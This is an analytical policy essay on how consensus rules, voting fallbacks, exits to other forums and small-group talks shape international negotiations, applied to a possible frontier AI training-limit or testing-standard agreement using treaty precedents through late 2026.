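Consensus can also produce a real prohibition if states act early enough. In 1995, CCW parties adopted a protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army depended on them. The United States, Russia and China later joined it. By contrast, armies have already used weapons with autonomous functions in Ukraine and the Middle East, and leading AI companies already depend on frontier training runs. States would probably find it easier to agree by consensus to ban an AI practice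 that no major developer yet relies on.

Its record since then is poor. RBC-Ukraine reports that the CCW has adopted no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That leaves out a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions after a war, but it is fair if one counts only limits on weapons themselves.

Consensus also does not guarantee that states will comply. Amended Protocol II binds Russia, and human rights investigators have documented Russian mines and booby traps in Ukraine that appear to violate it. A government that helped write a rule may be more willing to apply it, but it may also have agreed because the rule required no sacrifice at the time.

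Delegates in the expert group argued about this trade-off. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, Austria warned that adopting a poor definition merely to reach consensus could damage the subject for decades, while the United States said the group could have both quality and consensus. The American position is easier to hold for a state that doesn't need an agreement.

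### Why equal vetoes do not give equal influence

Austria formally had the same veto in Geneva as Russia. Any of the seven proposing states could have blocked the two-year mandate, but none did because the likely alternative was no mandate. A veto helps a state only when it prefers no agreement to the one on offer, and governments that want new rules rarely prefer that.

*In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002), by the political scientist Richard Steinberg, examines this problem in trade talks. The World Trade Organization (WTO) and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), decided by consensus. Steinberg asked why the United States and the European Community accepted a rule that gave the smallest member an equal veto, and how they still got results that suited them.

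Steinberg's answer depends on the stage of the talks. When governments launched a round of trade negotiations, the formal rule mattered a good deal. Weak states could refuse, so the mandate had to be broad enough for all of them to expect some gain. During the drafting, the two trading powers had the advantage because they wrote many of the first proposals, tested them in small closed meetings and brought them to the whole membership late, when changing one part could undo agreement on the rest. They also learned from the objections how little they needed to concede. Steinberg thinks powerful states like consensus partly because it gives them this information and partly because governments at home and abroad find the result more legitimate.

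Bargaining power counted most at the end of a round. In the round that created the WTO in 1994, the United States and the European Community left the old GATT and joined the new organisation, whose members had to accept nearly all of its agreements together, including one on intellectual property that many developing countries disliked. A country could still refuse the package, but it would have lost the access to the two largest markets that the old agreement had guaranteed.

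The Geneva talks fit only part of this account. Any state can block a decision under consensus, so Russia did not need a large market to do it. Shaping a decision takes more leverage, and the United States did better at that than the seven proposers. It had wanted a long process and no binding rules, and it got a shorter process that left the question of binding rules open.

If Steinberg is right, smaller states negotiating a frontier AI agreement should secure what they need in the mandate, while their vetoes carry the most weight. Later, Washington and Beijing could present a joint text and make access to chips or AI services depend on accepting it. They would first have to agree with each other, as the trading powers mostly did by 1994. If they don't, neither can use this method on the other, and under consensus each has a veto that the other can't easily get around.

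### Declaring consensus over an objection

Sometimes the chair declares consensus despite an objection. In the early hours of 11 December 2010, at the UN climate conference in Cancún, Bolivia's delegate Pablo Solón objected to the final package because he thought its emission pledges were far too weak. The conference president, Mexico's foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, replied that consensus did not mean unanimity or give one country a veto. She then declared the Cancún Agreements adopted, and delegates applauded.

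If consensus means that no participating state formally objects, there was no consensus in Cancún. But the parties to the UN climate convention have never agreed on a voting rule, so they take most decisions by consensus without having defined it. That gave Espinosa some room to rule that there was consensus. Bolivia protested and said it would go to the International Court of Justice, but the decision stood.

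Several circumstances helped her. Bolivia objected alone, whereas a year earlier in Copenhagen, Bolivia and a few other objectors had prevented the conference from adopting a text that the largest emitters supported. Bolivia's emissions were also tiny, so the other countries could carry out the package without it. And the package consisted of conference decisions rather than a new treaty that Bolivia would have had to ratify.

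A major power that is overruled can respond by blocking later work, as Russia did in the same climate talks. In Doha in December 2012, the Qatari president of the conference declared a package adopted although Russia was trying to object. The following June, in Bonn, Russia, Ukraine and Belarus refused to accept the agenda of one of the convention's two standing bodies unless it included a discussion of how the parties take decisions. The agenda also needed consensus, so that body lost its whole two-week session.

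A chair could do the same to the United States or China, but would gain very little. Neither country would have to sign the resulting treaty, and a training limit would fail if either stayed out. The ruling would also show every critical state that it could not rely on its veto, which was the reason for choosing a consensus forum. Overruling a lone objector is more likely to work when the agreement can do without that country and the major AI powers support the text. On a shared testing standard, for example, a small country with no frontier developer might be overruled as Bolivia was. Supporters should treat this as a last resort, since it depends on one person's willingness to overrule an objection.

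### Taking the subject to another forum

Supporters of an agreement can also start new talks elsewhere, without withdrawing from the old forum or changing its rules. A government invites whoever is willing, and the members of the old forum who objected have no veto in the new talks. States did this twice after consensus talks in the CCW had disappointed them.

In October 1996, after that year's weak mine protocol, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other governments by inviting them to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. Austria drafted a text, which governments negotiated at a conference in Oslo in September 1997. Only those that had first endorsed a declaration in favour of a ban could negotiate, and the rest could attend only as observers. This rule kept states that might have come mainly to slow the negotiations from taking part in them.

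The conference's rules also allowed a two-thirds vote, which mattered when the United States asked for exceptions. It wanted to keep using mines in Korea and to delay some obligations for up to nine years. Under consensus, the other countries would have had to satisfy the United States or give up. In Oslo, it could not find enough support and withdrew its proposals, and the delegates adopted the ban without a vote.

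Norway repeated the method for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. When the CCW's review conference of November 2006 failed to agree on negotiating a ban, Norway announced separate talks. In February 2007, 46 governments committed in Oslo to finishing a treaty by the end of 2008. They again made participation conditional on a declaration and allowed a two-thirds vote. Fifteen months later, 107 states adopted the text in Dublin.

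| | Mine Ban Convention | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | Oslo, 18 September 1997 | Dublin, 30 May 2008 |
| Rule for the text | Two-thirds vote available, not used | Two-thirds vote available, not used |
| Opened for signature | Ottawa, 3 December 1997 | Oslo, 3 December 2008 |
| In force | 1 March 1999 | 1 August 2010 |
| Parties | About 160 | About 110 |
| Military powers outside | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, both Koreas | The same states |

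For AI, the last row matters as much as the speed. The military powers stayed out even after the negotiations left the consensus forum, but the other states gained a treaty they could apply among themselves. The treaty also made the weapons less acceptable. The legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost disappeared, and the United States largely stopped using them for years, although it never joined.

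That pressure had limits. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia or its ally Belarus, gave notice that they would leave the mine treaty, citing the threat from Russia. Their governments had accepted the ban while they thought they could defend themselves without mines, and changed their minds when Russia, which is outside the treaty, looked more dangerous. Members of an agreement to limit AI training could face similar pressure to leave if a rival outside it kept building stronger systems.

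States that leave to negotiate elsewhere can still use their veto in the old forum. In 2011, the United States and others tried to add a protocol on cluster munitions to the CCW that would have allowed many of the weapons the new treaty banned. About 50 governments, most of them supporters of the ban, opposed the protocol, and it failed. The veto, which had frustrated these governments in 2006, let them block a weaker alternative to their treaty. But blocking it also left the major producers without any specific international limits on the weapons, and some defenders of the protocol thought partial limits on those producers were worth having.

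Supporters of a treaty can take the existing text with them when they leave a consensus forum. After India blocked the nuclear test-ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament in August 1996, Australia took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. After Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a consensus conference in March 2013, its supporters took it to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3.

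### Three ways out for autonomous weapons

The CCW itself provides one way out of the deadlock in Geneva. Under Article 8, any party can propose a new protocol, and the UN Secretary-General then asks all the parties whether they want a conference on it. If a majority agrees, he convenes one, and states outside the Convention can take part. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts the majority at 65 parties and counts 66 that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text.

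A margin of one is small, and a government that likes the text in principle may still hesitate to force a conference against Russian and American wishes. Article 8 also requires such a conference to adopt protocols in the same manner as the Convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so opponents would surely argue that consensus applies again. This route would avoid the veto over the mandate but might leave the veto over the text in place.

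The General Assembly is another possibility, because it decides by majority. On 29 October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution urging states to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The vote took place in the Assembly's First Committee, according to a Red Cross statement quoted by Anews, although Excélsior described it as a vote of the General Assembly. All UN members sit on that committee, so its result is a good guide to the final one, but the Assembly's plenary still has to adopt the resolution. The plenary adopted the previous year's resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions.

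Support in the Assembly has hardly changed since 2023, when the First Committee voted 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for the first resolution on the subject, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. That resolution was much easier to support than a call to negotiate because it mainly asked for a report. There were again five opponents in 2026, but the United States had joined them and India had left.

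With 163 votes for a resolution, campaigners can fairly say that a large majority wants negotiations, but those states will not necessarily all join a treaty. In August 2026 the campaign counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, but only a little over 70, including the 66 CCW parties, that were ready to negotiate from the experts' text. Halfway through the Geneva conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. These counts cover different groups of states, so they aren't strictly comparable, but a designer should expect support to shrink as the commitment becomes more specific.

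The October resolution does not itself open treaty talks. For that, the Assembly would need to set up a negotiating conference with dates and rules, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. It has already created another forum for discussion through a 2024 resolution, which led to consultations in New York in 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) urged states to use those consultations as a step towards a treaty.

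Finally, a government could invite willing states to separate talks, as Canada and Norway did. After the previous review conference also failed to agree on negotiations, diplomats objected that a ban would be of little use if the dozens of countries that joined it did not make the weapons and the countries developing them stayed away (Anews, *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots*, 2021).

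Supporters can reply that the mine treaty influenced some states that never joined it. They can also argue that autonomous weapons are relatively cheap to make, so many countries that don't produce them today could soon do so, and a ban would restrain those countries. This second argument is weaker for frontier AI because so few countries have the necessary computers and companies.

### Planning the exit for a frontier AI agreement

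A threat by other states to leave the consensus forum will persuade a holdout to compromise only if it prefers the compromise to staying outside the treaty they would make without it. If that treaty set a testing standard, the holdout's companies might have to pass the tests anyway to sell in members' markets, and its government would have had no say in them. The threat would then give the holdout a reason to negotiate seriously.

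With a training limit, the threat to go ahead without a holdout may have the opposite effect. In the earlier example of ten equal states, four contributed and gained 0.5 each, while every outsider gained 4. A major AI power might welcome limits on its rivals' training while it continued its own. If so, the threat gives it no reason to compromise. Supporters would first have to make staying outside less attractive.

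Designers should therefore plan the exit separately for each main obligation. If one text combines a training limit, a testing standard and incident notification, a state that objects to the limit can hold up all three. Drafting them as separate parts lets supporters take the testing standard to another forum while talks on the limit continue. But moving the other parts may make the limit harder to agree on, because a state that dislikes it might have accepted it in return for something in them.

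Supporters also need to decide beforehand what counts as failure. Consensus talks usually get more time, as in Geneva, and seldom collapse openly. After years of work, an extension can look like progress, and opponents can then argue that nobody should start separate talks before the official ones have finished. For autonomous weapons, that now means waiting until the end of 2028. In August, Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year negotiating mandate and said that states should use another route if the conference could not agree on one. Governments that want a frontier AI agreement could agree on a similar test, with a date, before they enter a consensus forum. They don't need the other members' permission, because the test concerns only what they themselves will do next.

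The earlier exits also depended on practical preparation. Canada and Norway each offered to host talks when the consensus forum disappointed its members, and were willing to annoy allies by offering. For AI, a host would need good relations with several of the states that make chips and chipmaking equipment, and would need to be able to withstand pressure from Washington or Beijing. Supporters should also keep a clean copy of the best text from before the last round of deletions. If they carry over only what every state accepted, the new talks will start from the old forum's weakest compromises.

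## Choosing a UN process that can fall back on a vote

A voting fallback lets the supporters of an agreement overrule an opponent without leaving for another forum. Russia could block agreement in the Geneva weapons talks by objecting alone, but it would have needed several dozen allies to do so in a UN process with a fallback. A fallback makes it much easier to adopt a text, but it gives a state whose participation is critical no new reason to join the treaty.

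### From the opening resolution to the vote

The talks start with a General Assembly resolution. Article 22 of the United Nations Charter lets the Assembly set up whatever subsidiary bodies it needs, so it can create a negotiating committee over the objection of any member, including the United States or China. It can also convene a separate conference.

A new committee has a default decision rule until it settles its own. Rule 161 in the United Nations' *Rules of procedure* applies the rules of the Assembly's own committees, which decide by simple majority, to every subsidiary body unless the Assembly or the body itself decides otherwise. So if the opening resolution leaves the decision rule open, states that want consensus have to win a majority for it. This default favors whichever side has more votes, whereas the existing rule in Geneva favored states that wanted to block progress.

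Delegates then negotiate and look for consensus. If they don't find it, someone has to announce that they have tried hard enough. This is usually the chair, on the advice of the bureau, a small group of officers from the different regions. A chair who gives up early looks biased towards the majority, but waiting until the last afternoon may leave too little time to vote on the disputed paragraphs.

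After the announcement, the committee votes. If the text passes, it goes to the Assembly's plenary, which makes its own decision before the treaty opens for signature. The losing side will find it hard to reopen a question, because United Nations rules require a two-thirds majority to reconsider a proposal at the same session.

### How the Assembly counts votes

Article 18 of the Charter gives each member one vote. Decisions on "important questions" need two-thirds of the members present and voting. The article lists these questions, which include recommendations on international peace and security, the admission or expulsion of members, and the budget. Other decisions, including whether to add a category to the list, need a simple majority.

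The Charter does not settle whether a resolution opening AI talks would be an important question. Its sponsors could present it as a matter of technology and development, while opponents could say that it concerns peace and security. The Assembly would decide, and states have fought over such decisions before. In 1971, before the vote that gave China's seat to Beijing, the United States and its allies tried to have the matter treated as an important question. They lost by 59 votes to 55, with 15 abstentions. Beijing's supporters then won by 76 to 35, just over the two-thirds majority that an important question requires.

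A draft needs only a simple majority in committee, even when the plenary will require two-thirds, so it can pass in committee and then fail in the plenary.

Since abstentions and absences do not count as votes, the number needed depends on how many members vote yes or no:

| Members voting yes or no | Yes votes for two-thirds | No votes that block two-thirds | Yes votes for a simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|
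| 193 (all) | 129 | 65 | 97 |
| 160 | 107 | 54 | 81 |
| 130 | 87 | 44 | 66 |
| 100 | 67 | 34 | 51 |

Regional groups cannot reach 65 no votes alone. The 54 African states would be 11 votes short if every member voted, and the 27 members of the European Union would be 38 short. The Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, has enough members, but about half of them would have to vote no together.

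If a rule requires two-thirds of the votes cast for or against, each vote against cancels two votes in favour, so a government that dislikes a text but abstains out of politeness gives up a good deal of influence. If a rule requires two-thirds of *all* members, the target stays at 129 votes, and every abstention or absence helps the opponents. Designers should check which of the two a draft rule uses.

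### Two votes on AI in 2026

Vote totals can differ widely even on nearly the same subject. In August 2025, the Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

When the Assembly voted on appointing the panel's members on 12 February 2026, the United States requested a recorded vote and called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Paraguay also voted no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. AP reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

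The majority's 117 votes, which did not include the leading AI power's, were 37 more than the 80 needed for two-thirds of the 119 votes cast. But 72 members took no part in the vote, and if the rule had required two-thirds of all members, the majority would have fallen 12 votes short.

The Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial matters, held the second vote on 24 November. It considered a Russian resolution supporting the same panel and dialogue, co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Brazil, India and China voted in favour. According to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), the draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few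 countries and companies and calls for wider access for developing countries.

These figures come from Russian officials and media, as does the explanation that Western states voted no to delay important decisions. Many of those states had voted for the panel itself nine months earlier, so it is at least as likely that they did not want to support a Russian initiative. Designers can expect the choice of sponsor to affect the vote count.

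The 79 votes were 58.1% of the 136 cast, which is enough in committee, but a two-thirds rule would have required 91. Russia could have reached two-thirds by winning over 12 of its opponents or 35 of the 42 states that abstained, or by persuading 18 opponents to abstain. The resolution was due to go to the plenary in December, where a simple majority would again be enough unless the Assembly treated it as an important question.

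Neither vote opened treaty talks. Appointing experts and supporting a resolution that praises their work commit a government to almost nothing. States may vote quite differently on a text they would later have to ratify.

### How the UN tax talks got their decision rule

The negotiations on a UN tax convention are much closer to what an AI process would look like, because they have a General Assembly mandate, a voting fallback and a powerful holdout. They began with a 2022 resolution from Nigeria on behalf of the African Group. Many developing countries felt that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich states, had given them too little say when it wrote the rules on taxing multinational companies.

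In late 2024 the Assembly set up a committee to negotiate a framework convention and two protocols. Bajpai (2026), in *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*, lists eight states that voted against its terms of reference: Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Britain and the United States. (Other counts give nine.)

The resolution did not say how the committee would take decisions. Hungary, speaking for the European Union, objected that any committee drafting a binding instrument needs to know this first, according to IISD's *UNGA Establishes Negotiating Committee for Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation*. The African Group preferred to leave the question to the committee's organisational session. Waiting was good tactics because the committee would start out deciding by simple majority under Rule 161, though this may not have been the group's reason.

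The United States withdrew on the first day of the session, which ran from 3 to 6 February 2025 in New York. In *Statement at the Session for the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee*, its representative, Shrier (2025), said the convention's goals were inconsistent with American priorities, objected to the move away from consensus and invited other states to join in opposing the outcome. The American delegates then walked out. No other delegation followed, though several shared the objection to voting.

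The rest of the session was mostly about the decision rule, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–6 February 2025* (2025). Many developing countries wanted a simple majority, and Tanzania argued that no country or group should have a veto. The European Union, Britain, Japan and others wanted consensus. Singapore warned that countries would not widely adopt tax rules passed by a simple majority. China and India asked for a compromise.

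Mexico and Norway proposed a fallback vote in the United Nations draft *Decision-making on matters of substance* (2025), which allowed a two-thirds vote on all matters of substance once consensus had failed. The next day, 54 African states submitted a draft with the same title that required a three-fifths vote on the protocols and left the convention itself under Rule 161. The chair, Ramy Youssef of Egypt, then tried to combine the two in a third draft. Before the committee could adopt it, France proposed an amendment, also on behalf of Italy, Malta, Czechia and Britain, to require consensus throughout.

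| Proposal | Vote needed for the convention | Vote needed for a protocol | Who announces that consensus has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| France and four others | None possible | None possible | Nobody |
| Mexico and Norway | Two-thirds | Two-thirds | The chair, upon the bureau's decision |
| African states | Simple majority | Three-fifths | Nobody |
| The chair (adopted) | Simple majority | Two-thirds | The chair, upon the bureau's recommendation, for protocols only |

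France argued that consensus does not mean unanimity and need not let a single state block the work, much as the conference president had said in Cancún. Ghana replied that the amendment would keep developing countries on the margins of decision-making, and called for a vote. The amendment lost by 42 votes to 98, with 10 abstentions. The committee then adopted the chair's draft without objection.

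If those 98 states voted the same way on a text, they would have 70% of the 140 votes cast. They would have four votes to spare under a two-thirds rule and 27 under a simple majority. This explains why states argued so hard about the threshold even though neither rule gives anyone a veto. At two-thirds, the African Group would need to keep nearly all its allies, so hesitant members of the majority could also ask for concessions.

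The result is a little odd, since adopting the convention is easier than adopting a protocol to it. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said it saw no reason for this, because the convention is the gateway to everything else. Singapore also asked for an explanation, according to UN Transcripts' *(7th meeting) Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee* (2025). The arrangement looks more like the outcome of a bargain than a design. The African states accepted a higher threshold for protocols and kept the default for the convention.

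Canada's group had been willing to accept a two-thirds threshold for everything. Japan and Israel went further and dissociated themselves from the outcome, and Japan said it would reconsider its future participation. By choosing a lower threshold, the majority thus lost some goodwill among states that might have accepted a higher one.

The rule for announcing failure also has gaps. Read literally, it requires the chair's announcement only before a vote on a protocol. For the convention, the committee must "exhaust every effort" to reach consensus, but nobody has to certify that it has done so. The rule also does not say how the bureau, which includes officials from China, Germany, India, Nigeria and Russia, agrees on its recommendation. If the bureau's members insist on consensus, one of them could hold up a vote meant to end a deadlock.

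### Where the tax talks stand

As of early December 2026, the talks continue without the United States. According to Bajpai, the committee is holding its sixth session in Nairobi from 30 November to 10 December, plans three more in 2027, and is due to submit a final text to the Assembly that September. Every other UN member was taking part as of February 2026, according to Eurodad's *Momentum builds in UN Tax Convention negotiations*. Eurodad, a network of campaign groups that wants a strong treaty, found the American absence "refreshing".

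It also argued that American companies will have to follow the tax rules of the countries where they do business, whatever Washington thinks of the convention. This argument works well for some kinds of agreement, because a government can require tests for AI models sold on its market just as it can tax services sold to its residents. But it can't use a market rule to inspect a data centre in Texas. Even on taxes, Washington has ways to respond, and Bajpai notes that national taxes on digital services have already caused friction with the United States.

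So far, the majority has not got the text it wants, even though it has the votes. A revised draft came out on 16 November, according to the Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*. In Nairobi, the African Group asked to restore a definition of illicit financial flows that the new draft had dropped. Pakistan complained that the draft grants no right to tax. Sierra Leone objected that the article on wealthy individuals, under which states would "explore" measures, ensures only "effective discussion about taxation", according to Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025).

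The majority could in principle vote such changes through, and may still do so in 2027. But it has reason to be careful, because many of the companies and fortunes it wants to tax are in countries that would have to ratify.

### A ban without the states that have the weapons

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is an example of a majority going ahead without consensus. By 2016, the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, had produced no treaty for twenty years. Supporters of a ban went to the General Assembly, which voted by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to convene a negotiating conference. The conference met in New York for about four weeks in 2017 and adopted the treaty on 7 July by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention.

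All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, and so did every country that relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence except the Netherlands, whose parliament had pressed the government to attend. The Netherlands asked for a recorded vote and cast the only vote against, while Singapore abstained.

The absent states could not have blocked the treaty by turning up. If all 35 states that had opposed the mandate had come and voted no with the Netherlands, the treaty would still have passed with 77% of the votes. Opponents would have needed 62 no votes to block it against the 122 in favor. By staying away, they gave up the chance to weaken the text, but they seem to have thought that taking part would do them more harm by making the ban look legitimate.

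The United States, Britain and France said on the day of adoption that they did not intend ever to join. The treaty entered into force in January 2021 and has more than 70 parties, none of which has nuclear weapons or belongs to NATO.

Supporters of the nuclear ban treaty never expected the nuclear-armed states to sign at once. They wanted to make nuclear weapons less acceptable, as the mine treaty had done for mines, and they point to pension funds that have stopped investing in the companies that make them. That may matter over decades, but the nuclear-armed states have kept modernising their arsenals, and most of the treaty's parties had already promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons.

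An AI training limit passed the same way would have the same problem, because most of the states voting for it would be giving up training runs they could not carry out.

### Does the possibility of a vote make holdouts bargain?

Supporters of voting fallbacks often say that the possibility of a vote is enough to make states negotiate. In *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?* (Bryce, 2026), David Azoulay of the Center for International Environmental Law says that "nobody wants to find themselves on the losing end of a vote". Several environmental treaties, including the Convention on Biological Diversity, allow votes but still prefer consensus.

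In the same article, Fernando Tormos-Aponte of the Just Transition Alliance, a coalition of environmental justice groups and labour unions, worries about the opposite effect, that countries facing a result they dislike may leave, as the United States left the Paris climate agreement. The United States (2024) made a related point about the UN tax talks before it withdrew from them, arguing in a March 2024 submission that a text without consensus support was unlikely to give any country material benefits.

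Both claims are plausible, but for different states. As with the threat to leave a consensus forum, a government does better to stay and bargain if the treaty will affect it even if it stays out, or if it expects to join eventually, while a government that can ignore the treaty loses little except face.

The tax talks fit this fairly well. European governments lost the vote on consensus but stayed, and a year later Eurodad complained that they were mainly trying to strip the draft of content. That is irritating for campaigners, but it is how reluctant states bargain. This doesn't prove that the voting rule caused them to bargain, since they might have negotiated just as hard under consensus. With a veto, they would probably have got more of what they wanted.

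The American withdrawal is weaker evidence for the other side than it first appears. The United States left three days before the committee adopted its rule and two weeks after a change of president. It rejected the aims of the convention as well as the procedure, so a promise of consensus might not have kept it in the talks. However, it had complained for some time about the move away from consensus, which probably contributed to its decision to leave.

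The law of the sea conference sought consensus for more than eight years before adopting its convention in 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States has never joined, even though other states agreed in 1994 to change the seabed-mining rules it had objected to. In the plastics talks, Saudi Arabia and its allies got the voting rule set aside early, and the talks ended in August 2025 without a treaty.

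States accept a voting rule more easily when no powerful government expects to lose something important, so the environmental treaties that allow votes and work reasonably well might have done so under consensus too. This is a flaw in the contrast that supporters of voting like to draw between those treaties and talks of the second kind. Bryce herself, who followed the plastics negotiations for years, doubts that a vote could have closed the gap between the two sides.

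A better argument for the fallback is that an early vote can be useful even if it doesn't make holdouts more cooperative. Alexandra Harrington, who chairs a task force on plastic pollution at the International Union for Conservation of Nature, told Bryce that an early vote would have shown which countries wanted a treaty. The others would then have had to decide whether to negotiate or leave. For AI, it would be useful to know who wants a treaty before spending three years on a draft. An early vote also keeps the majority from weakening a text for governments that may never ratify it. The risk is that a government that has publicly voted no finds it harder to change its mind later. An early vote would also push the United States to take a position while its president says he opposes any globalist regulation.

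### When to use it for AI

A UN process that can fall back on a vote is a reasonable choice for a testing standard or an incident notification system. These agreements can work without some large states, so the threat of a vote is credible.

A two-thirds threshold for all matters of substance seems better than the tax committee's mixture of thresholds. Russia's AI draft passed in committee with 57 states against it, and a standard adopted over that much opposition would leave out many of the markets that make a standard worth following. A two-thirds requirement would force sponsors to seek more support first. The rule should also name one person who can announce that consensus has failed, and set a date after which any state can ask for that announcement. Otherwise, a few reluctant members of the bureau can use up the negotiating time.

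For a training limit, outvoting the United States or China would achieve very little, and both governments know it. The majority would have to keep making concessions to them despite having the votes, as the majority in the tax negotiations seems to be doing for states that matter less. But a fallback vote becomes useful if Washington and Beijing have already agreed on a limit and want other countries to adopt it. Any other member of a consensus forum could then hold up the text, perhaps over an unrelated dispute, whereas a state that wanted to stop it in the General Assembly would need dozens of others to vote against both Washington and Beijing.

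## Starting with a small group of states

A General Assembly majority can do little to limit AI training until the United States and China want a limit. A designer may therefore prefer to start talks with those two governments, perhaps with a few others, and invite the rest later. Uninvited states have no say in these talks, but any participating state that is critical to the agreement can stop it by refusing to accept it, whatever the decision rule.

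### Groups of two, three and ten

Outvoting the United States or China on a training limit would achieve as little in a group of ten as in the General Assembly. The size of the group matters more for how easily its members can agree:

| | Two | Three | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible members | United States and China | The same, plus Britain or the EU | The same, plus chip suppliers and large markets |
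| Pairs of governments | 1 | 3 | 45 |
| Votes that stop a text under a two-thirds rule, if all vote | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Chance that all accept a clause, if each has a 90% chance of accepting it | 81% | 73% | 35% |

The odds in the last row hold only if governments decide independently, which they don't. Allies often follow each other, and drafters can change a clause to win over a doubter. The odds for ten are therefore probably better than 35%, but each extra government still brings its own objections.

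Talks between two governments are the easiest to arrange and keep confidential, but they have no mediator, and a quarrel between the United States and China over Taiwan or chips can stop them at once. A third government may help, as Britain did before the 1963 test ban, when its prime minister kept pressing both superpowers to settle. The third member is hard to choose, though, because China would probably see Britain as a second American vote, and the United States might see Russia as a second vote for China.

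The American, Chinese and Russian presidents held a three-way meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their joint text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), covers UN reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risks, but does not mention AI. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

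A group of ten could include the governments that control the chip supply chain, whose cooperation a training limit would need anyway. Taiwan is one of them, but Beijing would almost certainly object to it taking a seat as a state. The Asia-Pacific forum APEC avoids this problem by calling its members "economies", one of which is "Chinese Taipei", and an AI group could do the same.

### What the bargaining is about when votes don't matter

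One subject to settle is the agenda, because each government can refuse to discuss the topic the other cares about most. At the first official US-China dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese side objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). A training limit would make that dispute harder to avoid. If both countries stopped at the same cap, China could catch up, so Washington would want to keep its chip controls. Beijing would ask why it should accept a limit while Washington also restricts its access to chips.

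The order of the steps matters too, because neither side wants to stop first. In September, Trump said the American lead over China was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Suppose both countries promise to pause their largest training runs for six months, but only the United States does so. It could lose up to six months of that lead before it found out. If they instead pause for one month at a time and check before each renewal, the possible loss is about one month, as long as each check can be finished before the renewal is due.

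Each country must also approve a bilateral treaty through its own procedures. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve it, so 34 of 100 can block it. That vote may decide whether a treaty between Washington and Beijing takes effect. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, after the president had signed it. A president can avoid the Senate by making a political commitment instead, but his successor can drop it as easily. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* points out that Trump has two years left in office.

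Exit terms matter more in a small group because one departure is more likely to end the agreement, whereas a large treaty can usually survive it. The 1972 missile defence treaty between the United States and Moscow ended in June 2002, six months after the United States gave notice that it was withdrawing. For a training limit between two states, the notice period should be at least as long as either would need to restart its paused programme, so that the state that leaves doesn't get a head start.

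Then there is verification, which held up the nuclear test ban for years and may well do the same for AI.

### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Xi made a return visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. In the days before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng talked for about eight hours in New York, including about how the two countries might notify each other of AI incidents, The Tribune reported.

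The American record of the visit is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the countries "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and "agreed to establish" a channel for incidents. Xinhua, China's official news agency, reported the same two commitments in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

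Two matching official accounts are better than one, but they are not a jointly signed text, and they use different names for the subject. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while Xinhua wrote "artificial intelligence". Trump seems to mean AI in general by "super intelligence", but many researchers use the term for systems far more capable than people. No incident so far would count under that narrower meaning, so a treaty would need to define the term.

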